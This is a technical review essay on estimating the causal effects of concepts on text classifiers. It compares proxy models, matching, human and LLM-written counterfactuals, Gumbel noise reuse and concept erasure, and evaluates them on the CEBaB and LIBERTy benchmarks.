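*Causal Proxy Models for Concept-based Model Explanations* (Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) replaces the search for a match with a second model, called a causal proxy model. The proxy starts as a copy of the explained model, and its further training has two goals. On an ordinary review, it should produce the same output as the explained model. When it gets a review together with an instruction such as "change the service to good", it should produce the explained model's output for an approximate counterfactual of that review.

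During training, the approximate counterfactual can be a human edit of the original review or an exact match, which is another review with the desired service label and the same other labels. After training, the proxy needs only the original review and the instruction. The estimated effect is the proxy's output minus the explained model's output for the original review.

Wu and colleagues give the instruction in two ways. The simpler way is to append an artificial word to the review, one for each possible change, whose meaning the proxy learns during training. The other is to reserve part of the proxy's internal state for each concept. They run the proxy on another review with good service and copy the numbers in the part reserved for service into the same part of the run on the original review. The proxy receives no other information about the change in service, so training pushes information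 about service into that part. For BERT, each concept gets 192 of the 768 numbers in one vector at the tenth of twelve layers.

Which effect the proxy estimates depends on its training pairs. Its loss is lowest when it predicts the average of the outputs it is trained to imitate. If those outputs come from random exact matches, the lobster review's wording doesn't help predict whether the match's author is enthusiastic or lukewarm. The best prediction is then roughly the average over all the exact matches, 4.6 stars, which we could have computed by hand. Human edits keep much of the original writer's style, so a proxy trained on them can come closer to the individual effect.

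The results fit this account. For BERT, the proxies' error was 0.45 with human edits and 0.60 or 0.63 with sampled reviews, depending on the version. But Wu and colleagues also used human edits to measure the error, so some of the advantage may come from learning how the editors write.

They attribute the proxies' success mainly to the training goal rather than the additional texts, because an S-Learner given the same texts hardly improved. This comparison is weak because the S-Learner reduces every text to four labels and has few coefficients to estimate, so more data probably could not improve it much.

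A proxy also has two practical disadvantages: each explained model needs its own, and there is no matched text to inspect. An auditor can discard a bad match, such as a review praising excellent lobster paired with one describing decent pasta, but a proxy outputs only numbers. Wu and colleagues suggest deploying the proxy instead of the original model, since it classifies about as well and predicts its own responses to edited reviews better than it predicts the original's. This could suit a company that hasn't deployed a model yet, but it doesn't help a rejected applicant who wants to know about the model used to reject her.

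### Failures and how to notice them

Gat and colleagues had about 730 candidates for the 81 combinations of concept values, an average of nine each. When a combination has no candidates, exact matching returns no estimate, and the average over the remaining reviews describes only dinners with more common combinations. The analyst can detect this problem by counting the reviews without an estimate. That count doesn't help with embedding matching, which always returns the nearest candidate even if it is unsuitable, so the analyst should check how many matches have the right labels.

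Good labels may not be enough if the candidates are about a different subject from the original text. Gat and colleagues tested this on tweets, using only such candidates to estimate the effects of the writer's age, gender and job. Their trained encoder was barely better than random matching at identifying the direction of the effects, although it was better at estimating their size.

Abraham and colleagues use classifiers to predict the concept labels for both the S-Learner and Approx, so some of the labels are wrong. Their BERT classifier has a macro-F1 of 0.87, a score that averages its performance over the possible labels. If this meant that 87% of labels were correct, and the errors were independent, all four labels would be correct for only 57% of reviews, and for both a review and its match in only about a third of cases.

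Errors in different labels can bias the estimate in opposite directions. In the earlier dinner example, service has a true effect of 0.2, and the unadjusted difference is 0.5. Suppose 10% of the food labels are wrong at random. Among dinners labelled as having good food, the food was really good at 97% of the well-served dinners but at only 69% of the badly served ones. Adjusting for these labels gives an estimated effect of 0.34, so almost half of the confounding remains. If 10% of the service labels are wrong instead, the estimated effect falls to 0.13.

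Relabelling a sample of reviews by hand reveals these errors, which can't be seen from the estimates alone. A quicker check is to add errors on purpose and see how the estimate changes. Flipping another 10% of the food labels in the example raises the estimate from 0.34 to 0.41, which suggests that the existing errors had also raised it. Gat and colleagues report that their encoder did equally well when ChatGPT supplied the training labels instead of people. This is limited reassurance, because they treat the candidates' values for the concept being changed as known.

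Ignoring writing style when matching reviews can bias the estimated effect of a concept if style varies with that concept. Suppose a classifier has learned that long reviews tend to be negative, and restaurants with good service attract people who write briefly. The good-service reviews matched to bad-service ones will then be too short, and the estimate will attribute some of the effect of length to service, however many candidates are added. Gat and colleagues point out that if style is unrelated to the concepts, ignoring it does not bias the average effect in large samples, although a small set of candidates may happen to contain too many long reviews.

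One can check for bias by comparing the length and vocabulary of the originals with those of their matches. A systematic difference suggests bias but doesn't prove it. For example, bad service may make people write at length, in which case the difference in length is part of the total effect.

Neither Abraham and colleagues nor Gat and colleagues show how far off the estimate for a single review might be. Abraham and colleagues give standard deviations over five training runs of each classifier, which show how much the results depend on the run. Gat and colleagues give their main results as averages with no margin of error. For the lobster review, the three exact matches give an average effect of 0.6 with a standard error of about 0.25. That standard error reflects only chance variation in which matches were available, not wrong labels or differences between this diner and the others.

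An average effect may use the same candidate as the match for dozens of originals. If one unusual review supplies the missing rating in fifty cases, those fifty estimates share its error. A margin of error that treats them as independent will be too small, so the analyst should recompute the average with different samples of both candidates and originals.

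## Constructing the missing counterfactual

A matched review comes from a different diner. Researchers can instead try to produce the review the original diner would have written if the waiter had been friendly. Crowdworkers or a generative model can write it, or a simulation can generate it together with the original. Another approach leaves the text alone and removes the concept from the explained model's internal representation. Each method approximates the real process that turns a dinner into a review, and any difference between the approximation and that process can bias the estimated effect.

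### Reviews edited by people

Abraham and colleagues built the CEBaB benchmark from 2,299 original reviews on the restaurant website OpenTable. Each review could be edited in eight ways, by changing one of its four aspects to either of two other values. The benchmark contains 15,089 texts, with an average of between five and six edits per original. Five crowdworkers labelled each text for its four aspects and overall star rating.

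Researchers can use these labels to detect an edit that missed its goal or changed what the review says about the food as well as the service, but not to check whether the diner would have written the edited text, because the labellers know no more about the dinner than the editor did. The editor's guess is easier to trust for a one-line review than for a personal statement. An editor who gives an applicant a master's degree would have to invent part of the resulting career, and an instruction to hold everything else constant discourages that.

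Editors may also make changes unrelated to the goal, such as correcting the diner's spelling. CEBaB offers some protection against this, because two edits of the same review can form a pair. Editors produced both the version of the lobster review that calls the lobster terrible and the version that doesn't mention lobster, so corrected spelling would affect both.

### Images from a conditional autoencoder

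For images, Goyal and colleagues used a conditional variational autoencoder, which consists of two trained networks. The encoder turns an image into a probability distribution over latent vectors, z, which summarize its contents, and the decoder turns a z back into an image. Both networks also receive the image's class and the value of the concept, so that z ideally carries everything else about the image.

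Two methods estimate the average effect. Dec-CaCE uses only the decoder. It draws a random z, generates one image with the concept and one without, and averages the difference in the classifier's output over many draws. EncDec-CaCE starts from an actual image. It infers z with the encoder, generates a version with the concept reversed, and compares the classifier's outputs for the two images.

The table gives some of their results. For the scene images, they pasted an object, such as a dog, into photographs of bathrooms and showers. The percentages are the share of examples in each of the two classes that have the concept, and the last column is the unadjusted difference between conditional means.

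| Images and concept | True effect | Dec-CaCE | EncDec-CaCE | Unadjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bars, color (60% and 40%) | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| Bars, color (99% and 1%) | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Scenes, pasted object (60% and 40%) | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Scenes, pasted object (99% and 1%) | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.84 |

Dec-CaCE is close to the truth in every row, but EncDec-CaCE estimates are only about half the true size for the larger effects. The z inferred from an actual image may still contain traces of the concept, so reversing the label changes the generated image too little. The classifier may also respond differently to actual and generated images. Dec-CaCE avoids that problem by comparing two generated images, but it can't explain the output for any particular photograph.

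EncDec-CaCE seems to do much better on photographs of celebrities. When 99% of the women and 1% of the men in the training images were blonde, it estimated the effect of blonde hair at 0.513, against a reference of 0.523. But nobody knows the true effect. Goyal and colleagues computed the reference with another image generator, StarGAN, using the same procedure of comparing an actual image with a generated one. Any error caused by that procedure probably affects both numbers.

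The method assumes that the autoencoder separates the concept from whatever usually accompanies it. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that it might draw cars when it should draw bicycles, and that no statistical test can rule this out. They propose two checks, which they ran on images of colored digits. The first uses the class itself as the concept, which should have a large effect. They measured 0.152 out of a maximum of 0.2. The maximum is 0.2 because they average the size of the change in probability over ten digits, and moving all the probability from one digit to another changes two of the ten by 1. The second check uses a random label unrelated to the image, which should have no effect, and they measured 0.003.

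They say that failing a check suggests a seriously wrong estimate, but passing doesn't show that the estimate is right. The random label is an especially easy test because it isn't correlated with other concepts. An autoencoder that added a car along with every bicycle would still pass. A concept that is correlated with the class but known to have no effect, like color in the first row of the table, is a better check.

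### Asking a language model to rewrite the text

A language model can write counterfactuals faster than crowdworkers. Toker and colleagues gave Gemini four instructions for rewriting CVs, which differed in what they said about the concepts other than the one being changed. Suppose we want to change a 41-year-old applicant's education from a high-school diploma to a master's degree. In the simulation's causal graph, gender, race and age are confounders for the effect of education, and socioeconomic status, work experience, volunteering and certificates are mediators.

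| Instruction | What the prompt would say about the other concepts |
|---|---|
| Only Change | Nothing |
| Fix All | Keep all of them as they are |
| Fix Confounders | Keep gender, race and age as they are |
| Mediators and Confounders | Keep gender, race and age; the four mediators are listed, with no request to keep them |

The last instruction doesn't specify how the mediators respond to the new degree, so Gemini has to infer it. The simulation's equation for work experience is W = round(0.5A + 0.3E + ε_W), with age (A), education (E) and experience (W) all coded as levels. A master's degree is two levels above high school, so it adds 0.6 before rounding and often raises the applicant's experience level. A rewriter that relies on common sense might well lower it instead, since a 41-year-old who spent longer at university has had fewer years to work.

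Toker and colleagues conclude that these rewrites reflect heuristic assumptions rather than the process that generated the data. That is a fair description of their simulation, but it applies less clearly to real CVs, where common sense about degrees and careers could easily be more accurate than the simulation's equation. In either case, the accuracy of a prompted rewrite depends on how well the rewriter's general knowledge matches the population whose texts we want to explain.

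### Correcting for what the rewriter changes by accident

Even a rewriter that treats the other concepts correctly may change the spelling, tone or length. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) measured how much this matters for reward models, which score a chatbot's responses and help developers train it. They tested how a reward model's score for a film review depends on whether the review starts with a vowel, which should make no difference. They added typos only to the reviews that started with a vowel. GPT-4o, their rewriter, usually corrects typos without being asked.

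Their correction is to rewrite each text twice, once to change the attribute and once to change it back, and to compare the two rewrites with each other. They give these scores for two of the reviews:

| Original review | Score | Score after one rewrite | Score after two rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with a vowel, has typos | −7.6 | −5.6 | −5.6 |
| Starts with a consonant, has no typos | −5.2 | −5.2 | −5.1 |

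If we compare the originals with their first rewrites, starting with a vowel appears to lower the score by 2.0 for the first review and by 0 for the second, an average of 1.0. The typos cause this entire apparent drop. If we compare the two rewrites instead, the apparent drops are 0 and 0.1, an average of 0.05.

To see when the errors cancel, let W be the target attribute, Z the features that rewriting never changes, and ξ the features it may disturb, such as spelling. Suppose the score is a sum of two parts:

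R = a(W, Z) + b(ξ)

The difference between the two rewrites is then the effect we want, a(1, Z) − a(0, Z), plus the difference between two values of b. This second difference averages to zero if the rewriter changes spelling and similar features in the same way in both directions.

Both assumptions can fail. A rewriter might lengthen a review when making it positive and shorten it when making it negative, and the estimate would then include an effect of length. Additivity is also doubtful for a classifier that outputs a probability, because correcting a typo can shift a probability of 0.5 much more than one of 0.98. Using log-odds as the output would help. Reber and colleagues present their assumptions only as sufficient conditions, to show that the method can work.

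In the experiment with typos, the error from a single rewrite grew with the number of added typos, while the estimate from two rewrites stayed near zero. The difference was smaller in the experiment on how a review's length affects a sentiment classifier. Both estimates were near zero, although the one from a single rewrite drifted downward as longer reviews became more likely to be positive. For several leading reward models, the two-rewrite method gave very different effects from those that a plain comparison of means suggests. But the results for those models don't include a single-rewrite estimate, so they don't show how much the second rewrite contributed.

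The second rewrite is cheap. Reber and colleagues paid roughly $60 to rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice. However, it suits average effects better than a rejected applicant's own case, because the comparison leaves out the text that the screening model actually scored. It also can't undo every change. To make the second review in the table start with a vowel, GPT-4o changed "My girlfriend" to "An ex-girlfriend", and the second rewrite still described her as an ex.

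### Simulations that record the background

In Toker and colleagues' benchmark, LIBERTy, a program draws the values of each case's concepts from written equations, and GPT-4o turns them into a text of 300 to 350 words on average. GPT-4o's prompt contains these values but not the causal graph. It also contains a template, which shapes the text's structure, and a persona, which supplies incidental details about the writer.

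| Dataset | Templates | Personas | Pairs of texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews with nurses about workplace violence | One of ten questions for each concept, in random order, plus one of ten openings and one of ten closings | 500, each with three facts about a nurse | 1,317 |
| Posts asking for a diagnosis | Outlines of 1,310 posts on the website Reddit | 1,200, with facts about work, a hobby, and family or friends | 932 |
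| Personal statements in CVs | 1,235 outlines, based on 342 real statements | 990, with a motivation, a skill and a family anecdote | 998 |

After the program recomputes the concepts using the three-step procedure described earlier, GPT-4o writes the counterfactual text from the new values and the same template and persona. This keeps the whole background fixed only if GPT-4o adds no randomness.

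A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a sampler draws one at random. If we generate a CV for a woman and then another for a man, the sampler normally makes new draws, and the man may end up with a different life story. The story might have changed even if we had kept the gender the same. The measured individual effect would then combine the effect of gender with that of the new draws.

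Toker and colleagues therefore set the temperature, which controls the sampler's randomness, to zero, so that GPT-4o always chooses the most probable token. This alone would produce only one text for each combination of concepts, and they found such texts generic and repetitive. The templates and personas restore the variety, allowing 1,235 × 990, or about 1.2 million, texts per combination for the CVs.

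Thirteen annotators checked a sample of the texts. They could find or infer 94.2% of the concept values, but only 84.7% in the CVs. Toker and colleagues think this is probably because GPT-4o filters socially sensitive content more heavily. If neither version of a CV reveals the applicant's race, race will have little effect on a screening model, however the model would treat a CV that did reveal it. The annotators also rated how likely it was that the same person had written both texts in parallel worlds. The average rating was 4.44 out of 5, and 4.07 for the CVs.

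The two interviews with nurses discussed earlier differed in more than the concept, and so do other published pairs. In one such pair, an applicant's socioeconomic status changes from low to medium. The applicant also claims experience in leading teams, which the original statement doesn't mention, although status directly influences only volunteering in the equations. In another pair, a patient no longer has general weakness, and the sentence about fatigue disappears. But in the new post the patient complains that it is hard to keep up with a niece and nephew, which still suggests weakness.

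Like the rewording in the interviews, both changes count as part of the effect. A simulation can give exact effects for its own texts, but nobody can run one backward from a real applicant's CV, so simulations are mainly used to test other methods.

### Keeping the sampler's randomness

Setting the temperature to zero is not the only way to keep the sampler from spoiling the comparison. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, keep the randomness and reuse it. They rely on the Gumbel-max trick, which separates the model's probabilities from the random draws. For each token v with probability p_v, the sampler draws an independent number u_v from the Gumbel distribution, and it then chooses the token with the largest value of

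ln p_v + u_v

This selects each token v with probability exactly p_v. To generate the counterfactual text, we change the prompt and reuse the same u_v. In an invented example, a review can begin with "We" or "I", and the recorded noise is 0.3 for "We" and 1.2 for "I".

| Prompt | Probabilities of "We" and "I" | Value for "We" | Value for "I" | Chosen word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.6 and 0.4 | −0.51 + 0.3 = −0.21 | −0.92 + 1.2 = 0.28 | "I" |
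| Changed slightly | 0.5 and 0.5 | −0.69 + 0.3 = −0.39 | −0.69 + 1.2 = 0.51 | "I" |
| Changed a lot | 0.9 and 0.1 | −0.11 + 0.3 = 0.19 | −2.30 + 1.2 = −1.10 | "We" |

The original word stays unless the change makes it less likely relative to some other word. Chatzi and colleagues call this property counterfactual stability. It tends to prevent differences between the two texts that are unrelated to the concept.

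They store the random number generator's state at every step, which takes little memory, and use it to recreate the noise for each position. Restarting the generator from the same seed wouldn't work because they change a word in the middle of a response and let the model continue from there. The first draw of the new run would then go to a token that originally received a later draw.

For a text that already exists, we have no record of the noise that produced it. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete et al., 2024) shows how to draw noise that could have produced it. At each position, the method draws the highest value for the observed token and lower values for all the other tokens, then subtracts the model's scores to get the noise. In the example, if we know only that the review began with "I", we can infer that the noise for "I" was at least 0.41 higher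 than the noise for "We". Many pairs of noise values meet this condition, so repeated draws can give different counterfactual texts.

Reusing the inferred noise also makes the observed token more likely than it would be in a fresh draw. After the large change in the prompt, a fresh draw would choose "I" with probability 0.1. With noise inferred from the original, the probability is 0.25, because the noise now has to favor "I" by at least 2.20, and a quarter of the draws that satisfy the earlier condition do. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that token-level counterfactuals always raise the observed token's probability. This is harmless for "I", but the noise is tied to a position in the text rather than to an idea. If the new review has one extra word near the beginning, each later word gets the noise inferred for the word next to it in the original.

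A deeper difficulty is that other samplers give each token the same probability as the Gumbel sampler but produce different counterfactual texts. We cannot tell these samplers apart from observed text, just as we could not tell processes A and B apart by experiment. Ravfogel and colleagues justify the Gumbel sampler mainly on the grounds that psychologists and economists have long used similar models of choice. The ambiguity is no problem in a simulation, because the researcher chooses the sampler. But when a person wrote the review, the recovered noise describes a language model that stands in for the diner.

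*Gumbel Machine* (2026) generates counterfactual versions of student writing and uses recovered noise to adjust how closely each new text resembles the reference text. This is convenient for producing texts but a problem for explaining a model, because the resemblance between the two versions may come from the chosen setting rather than from anything known about the student.

### Removing the concept from the representation

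The remaining methods change the vector that represents the text inside the model, rather than the text itself. They remove the concept from this vector and compare the model's outputs before and after.

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) trains a linear classifier to predict the concept from the vector, then removes the direction the classifier used. It repeats this until linear classifiers can no longer predict the concept. LEACE, which Toker and colleagues tested, removes all linearly encoded information about the concept in a single step and distorts the vectors as little as possible. CausaLM retrains the language model that produces the vectors. Abraham and colleagues say this extra training makes the concept hard to recover but preserves information about potential confounders. INLP and LEACE need access to the model's internals, and CausaLM needs access to its training, so an outsider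 who can only submit texts to a screening model cannot use any of them.

None of these methods takes the concept's new value as an input. For a review that complains about the food, they give the same estimate for changing the complaint to praise as for removing any mention of food. For BERT, the average effect of the first change is almost twice that of the second. At best, removing a concept estimates the effect of changing it to "not expressed". Removing gender from the representation of a woman's CV, for example, does not produce the representation of a man's CV. Toker and colleagues therefore applied LEACE only to the medical posts, where a concept such as headache can be absent.

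Erasing a concept with LEACE may not even produce a representation in which the concept is "not expressed", because LEACE moves every vector to the average position along the directions it removes. Suppose one coordinate is +1 for good service, −1 for bad service and 0 for no mention, and these make up 60%, 20% and 20% of reviews. The average is 0.4, so a complaint about the waiter moves from −1 to 0.4, which is closer to mild praise than to no mention.

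Confounding causes a larger error. Take the earlier model with output = 0.2 + 0.5·food + 0.2·service, and suppose that its internal vector consists of just these two numbers. Good food is 60 percentage points more common when the service is good. After LEACE, the average vector must be the same for well-served and badly served dinners, so food has to change too:

service → 0.5

food → food − 0.6·(service − 0.5)

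For a dinner where both were good, LEACE lowers the output from 0.9 to 0.65. Moving service alone to 0.5 would have lowered it only to 0.8. For badly served dinners, LEACE raises the output by 0.25 instead of 0.10. The two changes of 0.25 add up to 0.5, the unadjusted difference between well-served and badly served dinners, although the true effect of service is 0.2.

INLP does worse in this example. After it removes the service coordinate, food still predicts service correctly for 80% of dinners, so the next round removes food as well. CausaLM can be trained to preserve food, but a vector that preserves it perfectly also lets a classifier predict service with 80% accuracy. The goals of preserving food and removing service therefore conflict, and the conflict grows as the confounding gets stronger.

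Ravfogel and colleagues give some evidence that changes inside a model also spread beyond their target in practice. They edited a language model's weights to move the Louvre from Paris to Rome and regenerated the model's own sentences about the museum with the inferred noise. In one original sentence, Bernard le Gendre founded the Louvre in Paris in 1308; in the new version, Pope Hadrian founded it in Rome in 1108. Even continuations of unrelated Wikipedia sentences changed by 10 to 15%, measured by the edits needed to turn one version into the other. Other interventions, including one that steered the representation of gender, had larger side effects.

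### What each method holds fixed

The table compares how these methods treat the background of a case, meaning everything behind the text that the concepts do not explain.

| Method | Background that stays fixed | Background that can differ |
|---|---|---|
| Human edit | What the original wording preserves of the diner and the diner's style | Anything the editor fails to imagine, plus the editor's own habits |
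| Autoencoder, two generated images | A randomly drawn z and the class | No actual case is involved |
| Autoencoder, actual and generated image | An estimate of the actual image's z, and the class | Details lost in compression |
| One rewrite by a language model | What the rewriter carries over from the text | The noise behind the mediators, which the rewriter has to guess, and incidental features such as spelling |
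| Two rewrites | Features that rewriting never changes | Incidental features, which match only on average |
| Simulation at zero temperature | All of it: the noise in the equations, the template and the persona | None |
| Shared sampling noise | The random draw for each token and position | For human texts, the writer's actual background |
| Removal from the representation | The text itself | Confounders encoded along with the concept |

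Before trusting an estimate, an auditor can inspect a sample of pairs as follows.

- Ask people who don't know the goal to label every concept in both texts. The target concept should have its new value, and the confounders should be unchanged.
- Count how often the mediators change. If they never do in a hundred pairs, the estimate is close to a direct effect, whatever the prompt asked for.
- Look for claims that appear in only one text, such as the applicant's experience in leading teams, and ask whether the concept could plausibly have caused them.
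- Compare length, spelling and tone over all the pairs. Differences that mostly go in one direction will bias the average effect.
- Change the concept back and run the explained model again. If its output differs from the output for the original, rewriting alone affects the model.
- Have the rewriter produce a new version with the concept unchanged. The resulting shift in the output shows how large an individual effect must be before it means anything.

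## Testing an estimate against a reference effect

Researchers can find bad counterfactuals by inspecting pairs of texts, but to measure how far an estimated effect is from the true one, they need both the original text and a counterfactual they trust. They run the explained model on both texts and subtract one output from the other to get a reference effect. Then they apply the explanation method to the original text alone and compare its estimate with the reference.

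Two benchmarks supply such pairs. Crowdworkers wrote the counterfactuals in CEBaB by editing restaurant reviews, while those in LIBERTy come from simulations. Explanations based on texts written by a language model did best on CEBaB but worse than every matching method on LIBERTy.

### Three distances between two effects

Suppose a screening model gives each CV a probability of being weak, qualified or outstanding. For one applicant the probabilities are (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). For the counterfactual CV, in which she has a master's degree, they are (0.2, 0.4, 0.4). The reference effect r is the change from the first to the second, (−0.3, +0.1, +0.2). An explanation method estimates the effect e as (−0.2, +0.2, 0). The estimate correctly shows that the degree makes "weak" less likely, but it adds all of the probability lost from "weak" to "qualified" and none to "outstanding".

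Abraham and colleagues score estimates with three distances, which later work on both benchmarks also uses:

cosine distance = 1 − (r · e) / (‖r‖ ‖e‖)

L2 distance = ‖r − e‖

norm difference = | ‖r‖ − ‖e‖ |

The length ‖r‖ of a vector r is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Here ‖r‖ is 0.37, ‖e‖ is 0.28, and r · e is 0.06 + 0.02 + 0 = 0.08. The first row of the table gives the resulting distances, and the other rows give those for three other estimates of the same effect.

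| Estimated effect | Cosine | L2 | Norm difference | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.20, +0.20, 0) | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| Half the true effect: (−0.15, +0.05, +0.10) | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| The true effect reversed: (+0.30, −0.10, −0.20) | 2.00 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.92 |
| No effect: (0, 0, 0) | undefined | 0.37 | 0.37 | undefined |

Cosine distance ignores size, so an estimate with the right direction but half the true size gets a perfect score. An explanation with every sign wrong can get a perfect score on norm difference, which ignores direction. L2 distance responds to both kinds of error but doesn't show which one occurred. It also makes small effects look easy to estimate. If the true effect were (−0.01, +0.01, 0), a method that always estimated zero effect would have an L2 distance of only 0.014.

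Toker and colleagues report the mean of the three distances, averaged first over the cases with the same concept change and then over the changes. When effects are small, cosine distance dominates this mean because it can reach 2 even when the output hardly changes, and the direction of such a small change can be mostly noise. Gat and colleagues had this problem with their data on tweets. For a model that responded only weakly to the writer's age, gender and job, ChatGPT's rewrites had an L2 distance of 0.22 but a cosine distance of 0.74.

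### Whether the order is right

Some methods don't output effects. A TCAV score, for example, describes how the output responds to a small step inside the network. It isn't on the same scale as a change in probability, so the three distances aren't meaningful for it. Toker and colleagues therefore add order-faithfulness, which measures how often the explanation ranks two concept changes in the same order as their reference effects. It is based on a property that Gat and colleagues had defined.

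Suppose the same applicant could instead have earned a professional certificate. The certificate's reference effect is (−0.10, +0.05, +0.05), and the explanation's estimate is (−0.25, +0.10, +0.15). To compute order-faithfulness, we subtract the certificate's effect from the degree's, once for the reference effects and once for the estimates, and compare the signs.

| Degree minus certificate | Weak | Qualified | Outstanding |
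|---|---|---|---|
| Reference effects | −0.20 | +0.05 | +0.15 |
| Estimated effects | +0.05 | +0.10 | −0.15 |
| Same sign? | no | yes | no |

One sign in three agrees, so the score for this pair of changes is 0.33. The overall score is an average over cases and pairs of changes.

The measure is designed so that dividing every estimate by 100 doesn't change the score. An error that is the same for every change, such as a shift in the output from rewriting the text at all, doesn't affect the score either. But swapping two nearly equal effects is penalized as heavily as ranking a negligible effect above a large one. The measure also compares signed values, so a change that lowers the probability of "outstanding" by 0.3 ranks below one that raises it by 0.01, although most people would call the drop more important.

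### Restaurant reviews, 2022 and 2023

Abraham and colleagues used CEBaB to test six published methods: the unadjusted difference in means, the S-Learner, TCAV, ConceptSHAP, INLP and CausaLM. (ConceptSHAP divides the credit for a model's accuracy among the concepts.) As a baseline they used Approx, which picks a random real review with the desired labels. Most methods failed to beat it. According to Gat and colleagues, Approx was the best method overall, and the S-Learner also did well. Neither needs access to the explained model, unlike TCAV, ConceptSHAP, INLP and CausaLM.

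Gat and colleagues then compared several kinds of matching with counterfactuals written by language models. They explained five sentiment models: DistilBERT, BERT and RoBERTa, which they had trained on the original reviews, and two versions of the chat model Llama 2, which they only prompted. The errors below are means over the five models, the three distances and 24 concept changes, six for each aspect of a dinner.

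| Source of the counterfactual | Error with one text | Error with ten texts |
|---|---|---|
| T5, trained on human edits | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| ChatGPT, shown three human edits | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| ChatGPT, shown none | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Match by an encoder trained for matching | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Approx | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Match by a general-purpose sentence encoder | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Match by an encoder trained to predict the stars | 0.66 | 0.53 |
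| Random review with the new concept value | 0.66 | 0.54 |

One generated text gave a lower error than ten averaged matches of any kind. With a single match, choosing at random gave an error only 0.08 higher than choosing by concept labels. So on CEBaB, keeping the diner's own text helped most, and choosing the other diner more carefully helped much less. When Gat and colleagues added the human edits themselves to the candidates, the trained encoder's error fell to 0.09, which means that it selected the right text when it was available.

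### Simulated interviews, posts and CVs

Toker and colleagues released LIBERTy in January 2026 and published it that July in the Findings of ACL 2026. They tested the explanation methods on the same five models they had scored for sensitivity, three trained on the simulated data and two only prompted. Gemini wrote the counterfactuals for the generation method. The matching methods averaged the outputs for the three best matches.

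| Method | Error | Order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Match by an encoder trained to predict the outcome | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Match by predicted concept probabilities (ConVecs) | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Approx | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Match by a general-purpose sentence encoder | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Match by DeBERTa without further training | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Counterfactual written by Gemini | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| LEACE (medical posts only) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

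The errors in this table cannot be compared with those for CEBaB because the outputs have three classes instead of five and the effects differ in size. Only the order of the methods within each table is informative. On CEBaB, generated texts had about half the error of Approx. Here they had a larger error than Approx for 13 of the 15 combinations of model and dataset. The two exceptions are the prompted models on the CVs, and for one of them, GPT-4o, generated texts had the lowest error of any method (0.43).

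Matching with an encoder trained to predict the outcome also ranked differently on the two benchmarks. It was the best method on LIBERTy, but on CEBaB, with one match, it was no better than choosing at random. Toker and colleagues think that such training produces better matches because it gives the encoder representations suited to the task, but that doesn't explain why similar training failed on CEBaB's restaurant reviews. It is also hard to see why the method's error for DeBERTa on the interviews was only 0.11, since matches with the same outcome as the original ought to make effects look too small. Approx is a safer standard for comparison, because it beat the general-purpose sentence encoder on both benchmarks and its matches don't depend directly on the outcome.

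### Whether 0.49 is a coin toss

An explanation that ordered concept changes at random would agree with the reference on half of the signs on average, so its expected order-faithfulness is 0.5. The results tables in Toker and colleagues' paper don't include a random baseline or margins of error. But each dataset has about 310 to 440 original texts with three counterfactuals each, and a rough calculation from these numbers suggests that random guesses would usually score between 0.46 and 0.54 for any one explained model. Gemini's counterfactuals therefore ordered the effects no better than chance on average.

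The average hides a good deal, however.

| Explained model | Interviews with nurses | Medical posts | CVs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| T5 | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Llama-3.1 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4o | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.60 |

Only four of these fifteen scores are in the range expected from guessing. For the three trained models on the interviews, the generated texts clearly contain information about the order of the effects. For Llama, the scores are too low to come from guessing. If the explanation had really put 90% of the comparisons on the medical posts in the wrong order, reversing its answers would give an excellent explanation, which seems unlikely.

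Ties are a more plausible cause. If Llama's output is the same for two of Gemini's rewrites, the estimated difference between the two changes is zero and has no sign. The definition of order-faithfulness doesn't cover ties. If they count as disagreements, a method with many ties can score far below 0.5 without reversing the order of any effects. This scoring would favor the matching methods, since averages over three matches are less likely to tie. Ties can't explain the whole gap, though, because without Llama the generated texts average 0.54 and Approx averages 0.72.

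Toker and colleagues also ranked the concepts by their importance across a whole dataset, using absolute average effects. On the interviews, the generated texts put 77% of the pairs of concepts in the right order, almost the same as Approx (78%). They did worse on the CVs (60% against 69%) and much worse on the medical posts (48% against 84%). Each ranking covers only seven or eight concepts. A random order of seven concepts gets half of the 21 pairs right on average, with a standard deviation of 16 percentage points. A single model's score of 76% is therefore weak evidence that a method works, and even the averages over five models could be partly due to chance, because all five rankings use the same texts.

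### Why the order of the methods reversed

Toker and colleagues suggest that CEBaB favors generated texts because its references are human edits. People and language models both change as little of the text as possible, which is easy to imitate when the text is one or two sentences long. In their view, a test against human edits measures how well a language model mimics human editing and does not assess causal effects.

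Some of the results on CEBaB support this. The best generator there was T5, which Gat and colleagues had trained on human edits from the same benchmark. ChatGPT did slightly better with three such edits in its prompt than with none. But the differences are small, and even without examples ChatGPT had an error of 0.32, far below the 0.52 of the best matching method. If imitation explains that result, ChatGPT's edits must resemble those of CEBaB's crowdworkers because it edits sparingly by default, not because it learned how they write.

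The tweets provide a better test, because no human wrote the references. GPT-4 produced them by editing a tweet so that, for instance, a farmer seemed to have written it. ChatGPT's rewrites again did best, with a mean error of 0.39, against 0.59 for the trained matching encoder and 0.66 for random matches. All the candidate matches were about a different subject from the original tweet, which put matching at a disadvantage. The result suggests that it doesn't matter whether a person wrote the reference. In both CEBaB and the tweets, the references are edited versions of existing texts, whereas in LIBERTy GPT-4o writes the counterfactual afresh from the new concept values.

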